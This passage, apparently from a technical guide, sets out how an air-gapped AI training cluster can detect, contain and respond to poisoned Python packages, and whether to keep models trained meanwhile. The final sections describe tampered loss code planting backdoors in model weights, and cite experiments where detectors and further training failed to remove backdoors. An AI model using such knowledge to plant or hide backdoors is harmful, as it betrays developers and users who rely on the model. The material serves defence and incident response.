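export OSV_SCANNER_LOCAL_DB_CACHE_DIRECTORY=/srv/advisories
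osv-scanner --offline -L sboms/node-017.cdx.json
```

A daily routine could look like this:

1. The staging machine downloads the database. It also asks PyPI for the current status of every package that the team has admitted, and notes any that PyPI has quarantined or removed.
2. Someone carries both files across, or a one-way link sends them.
3. A program on the isolated side compares them with the internal index and with the SBOMs of all machines and container images, including old SBOMs.
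4. If it finds a match, the internal index immediately stops offering the release.
5. A member of staff confirms the warning and deletes the release from the index, caches and container images. They keep one copy as evidence where no installer can reach it.
6. The team adds the file's hash to a list of forbidden files on both sides of the gap, so that a later transfer or a restored backup does not bring it back.

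A laboratory that brings in packages once a month should still bring security warnings across the air gap every day. Otherwise, a poisoned release could run for weeks after others have removed it.

The fourth and fifth steps are separate because warnings can be wrong. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that the collection from which GitHub imports its malware warnings has a folder of retracted reports. GitHub publishes new warnings without human review because hours matter when a package is stealing passwords. As a safeguard, GitHub stops the entire import if the number of warnings exceeds a set limit, and it can undo a whole batch at once. An isolated site could set a similar limit, since a false warning about PyTorch would halt most of its work.

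Deleting a single release can be awkward because Bandersnatch's `delete` command removes the whole package. Its `verify --delete` command removes files that no longer belong in the mirror, and adding `--dry-run` shows the result without deleting anything. Bandersnatch's PyPI page marks both commands as dangerous. One user could not delete a withdrawn package, apparently because the command looked for information that was no longer on PyPI. The team should practise a deletion on the isolated side before it needs one.

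### Limiting what admitted code can reach

Since some bad releases will get in, the network should limit what they can do. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), Google's advice from July 2026, recommends dividing a network into segments and allowing only listed connections out of each. In cases that Google investigated, TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM, tried to move from compromised AI software into the rest of the victim's network.

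On a training cluster, the natural division is into a zone for building packages, a zone for training, and a store for model weights. A training job needs very few connections to other systems:

- It fetches packages from the internal index.
- It reads training data.
- It adds new files to the weight store.

Firewalls can block everything else by default. The table shows how each measure restricts a payload in a training job or a build.

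| Measure | What it prevents | What the payload can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate zones | Reaching stored models from a build, or build tools from a training job | Damage whatever is in its own zone |
| No connections between zones by default | Spreading, or taking orders from an insider in another zone | Misuse the few connections that the job needs |
| Few credentials on each machine | Stealing access to other systems | Use the job's own permissions |
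| Read-only access to packages and data | Destroying datasets, or poisoning packages that others install | Read the data, and falsify results in memory |
| Permission to add models but not change them | Destroying or replacing earlier models | Save a new model with a backdoor in it |

Tampered loss code gets past all of these measures because it needs only the permissions any training job must have. The measures work much better against theft, spreading and destruction. They also protect the older models the developer will need if it has to repeat some training.

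Vanderlee and Carrera recommend using a fresh build machine for each job, so that a payload in one build cannot persist and alter the next. They also recommend replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire within minutes. Their examples depend on online services such as GitHub, but an isolated site can run its own service that issues a credential for each job and revokes it when the job ends.

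### Watching for a payload from inside

An attempted upload that fails at the air gap is evidence of an attack if something records it. If the cluster has no DNS server, a payload's lookup fails and may leave no trace. The site can instead run a DNS server that logs every query and resolves only internal names. Its log would have shown many lookups under h4ck.cfd from the poisoned torchtriton, and lookups of models.litellm.cloud from LiteLLM 1.82.8. A second machine can receive and record traffic sent directly to outside addresses without forwarding it.

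Some legitimate packages also try to contact the internet, for example to check for updates or download a model. Staff should switch these features off where they can and list the destinations that packages still try to reach. Any attempt to reach a destination not on the list then needs an explanation. Such attempts are easier to spot on an air-gapped network than on a connected one, where the transfer of a stolen file can go unnoticed among thousands of normal connections.

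Unexpected programs are another sign of a bad package. In March 2026 attackers added a malicious dependency to axios, a JavaScript package for web requests. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) advises organisations to record how tools that use axios normally behave and to raise an alarm when they do something else, such as opening a command shell. This method suits training jobs well because they start much the same programs every time.

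Staff can also use a separate machine to check for changed files each night by comparing everything in site-packages with saved hashes, with priority given to new `.pth` files and `sitecustomize.py`. The hashes should be stored on that separate machine, because a payload could change any kept on the machine being checked. For the same reason, each machine should send its logs to a server that lets it add entries but not alter old ones.

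None of these methods would reveal tampered loss code.

### The response, in order

Suppose a warning about batchfeed 1.4.0 arrives nine days after the team admitted the package. ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists three ways to deal with a compromised package: patch it, isolate it or remove it. The order of work matters because a hasty removal can destroy evidence and leave the payload running.

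**Finding the affected machines.** Staff block the release on the internal index and search the SBOMs, including old ones. CISA also tells organisations to search their internal package stores for cached copies. Binarly's search shows why staff must check every container image built on an affected one. If batchfeed ran on a build machine, every package built there since then is suspect.

To preserve the evidence, staff disconnect each affected machine from the other zones but leave it switched on. They copy its memory first, because that disappears when the power goes off, and then its disks and logs. Without this evidence, they may be unable to establish what the payload did to a model. If the payload is deleting files, staff should switch the machine off at once, even though any memory they haven't copied will be lost.

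**Rebuilding the machines.** Uninstalling a package removes the files that the installer put there, but not those that the payload added later, such as the `.pth` file left by the malware in mailreader. For axios, CISA advises reverting to an earlier version, deleting the malicious dependency's folder and continuing to search for signs of the attack. That is a weak remedy if the payload has run, because the payload installed a program for controlling the machine remotely. Erasing the machine and reinstalling it from an image made before the intake is safer, and easier than proving that nothing remains. The site needs to keep such images and the last good release of each package, because it cannot quickly download replacements.

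**Replacing credentials.** *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026), an advisory from Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA), tells victims to assume that every secret an affected environment could reach is exposed. Staff should cancel the old credentials immediately but issue new ones only to rebuilt machines, because the payload may still be able to read them on the others. They should start with the staging machine, because the payload may already have sent its credentials to a thief over its internet connection.

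Replacing only some of the credentials can lead to another attack. According to the security company NopalCyber (2026), the attackers who poisoned Trivy used credentials that had stayed valid after an incomplete replacement. Jensen and Wang likewise traced the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM to an exposed key that nobody had revoked. A list of the credentials on each machine, made in advance, helps staff replace them all. Staff should then try the old credentials to confirm that they no longer work.

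Some of the official advice assumes an internet connection:

| Advice | Source | On an isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously compare SBOMs with new warnings | Vanderlee and Carrera | Needs a connection, or a daily transfer of the database |
| Search package stores for cached copies | CISA | Works |
| Return to an earlier safe version | CISA | Works if the site has kept that version |
| Block and watch connections to the attackers' servers | CISA | The air gap blocks them, but staff can search the logs for attempts |
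| Replace every exposed secret | CSA Singapore | Works for internal systems; secrets for online services need a connected machine |

### Whether to trust models trained in the meantime

The guidance from Google, CISA and Singapore deals with machines and credentials. An AI developer must also decide what to do with models it trained while batchfeed 1.4.0 was installed. The developer's records of training runs and their lock files show which models are affected.

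The next step is to find out what the payload could do, which the air gap makes easier. On a connected machine, a payload may have downloaded more code that nobody kept, so the victim cannot know everything that ran. On an isolated cluster such a download fails, so unless an insider was involved, all the malicious code came in through intake and analysts can study it. If they understand all of it and it only steals passwords, the developer can reasonably keep the models.

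If part of the payload remains unexplained, the developer may want to test the models for backdoors. Finding one would confirm that a model is compromised, but accuracy tests and backdoor detectors cannot show that a model is clean when nobody knows what trigger to look for. In experiments by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov and by Chen and colleagues, every detector they tried missed the planted backdoors. Both experiments used fairly small models, and a careless attacker might hide a backdoor less well.

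Further training is not a reliable cure either, since in the tests by Chen and colleagues it weakened the backdoors without fully removing them.

A more specific check uses the developer's own training records, which usually include the logged loss and regular checkpoints, or copies of the model saved partway through training. Researchers can load a checkpoint on a clean machine, recompute the loss on the same batch with clean code, and compare it with the logged value. A clear difference would suggest that someone had tampered with the loss. A match would not rule out tampering, because the payload could have logged a false value or altered only some batches.

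The safest remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before the intake. For example, suppose a training run began on 1 June and saved a checkpoint every night, and the team admitted batchfeed 1.4.0 on 20 June and received the warning on 29 June. If the team resumes from the 19 June checkpoint, it repeats nine or ten days of training instead of four weeks. This works only if the payload could not change older checkpoints, so training jobs should be able to add files to the weight store but not alter existing ones. Researchers should also load the checkpoint in a mode that reads only numbers, because PyTorch's usual file format can carry code that would infect the rebuilt machine.

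The decision depends on what the investigation has established:

| Finding | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| The release was present, but the logs and evidence show that its code never ran | Keep the models |
| The payload ran, and analysts understand all of it and found nothing that affects models | Keep them after comparing their hashes with separate records |
| The payload changed the training code or the weights | Discard them and resume from an earlier checkpoint |
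| The payload affected only the compiler, and the weights are intact | Compile the models again with a clean compiler |
| Part of the payload remains unexplained | Do not release the models; repeat the training if they are meant for important uses |

The last decision can be very expensive for a large model, so a developer will be tempted to accept a clean test result instead. That may be defensible for an internal experiment that nobody will rely on. It is harder to defend for a model that will handle private data or write software, because an attacker could use a backdoor in it as soon as the model is public.

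If the developer has already published the weights, it can, like PyPI, withdraw the files and warn its users, but it cannot delete their copies. Users on isolated networks may not hear the warning for some time.
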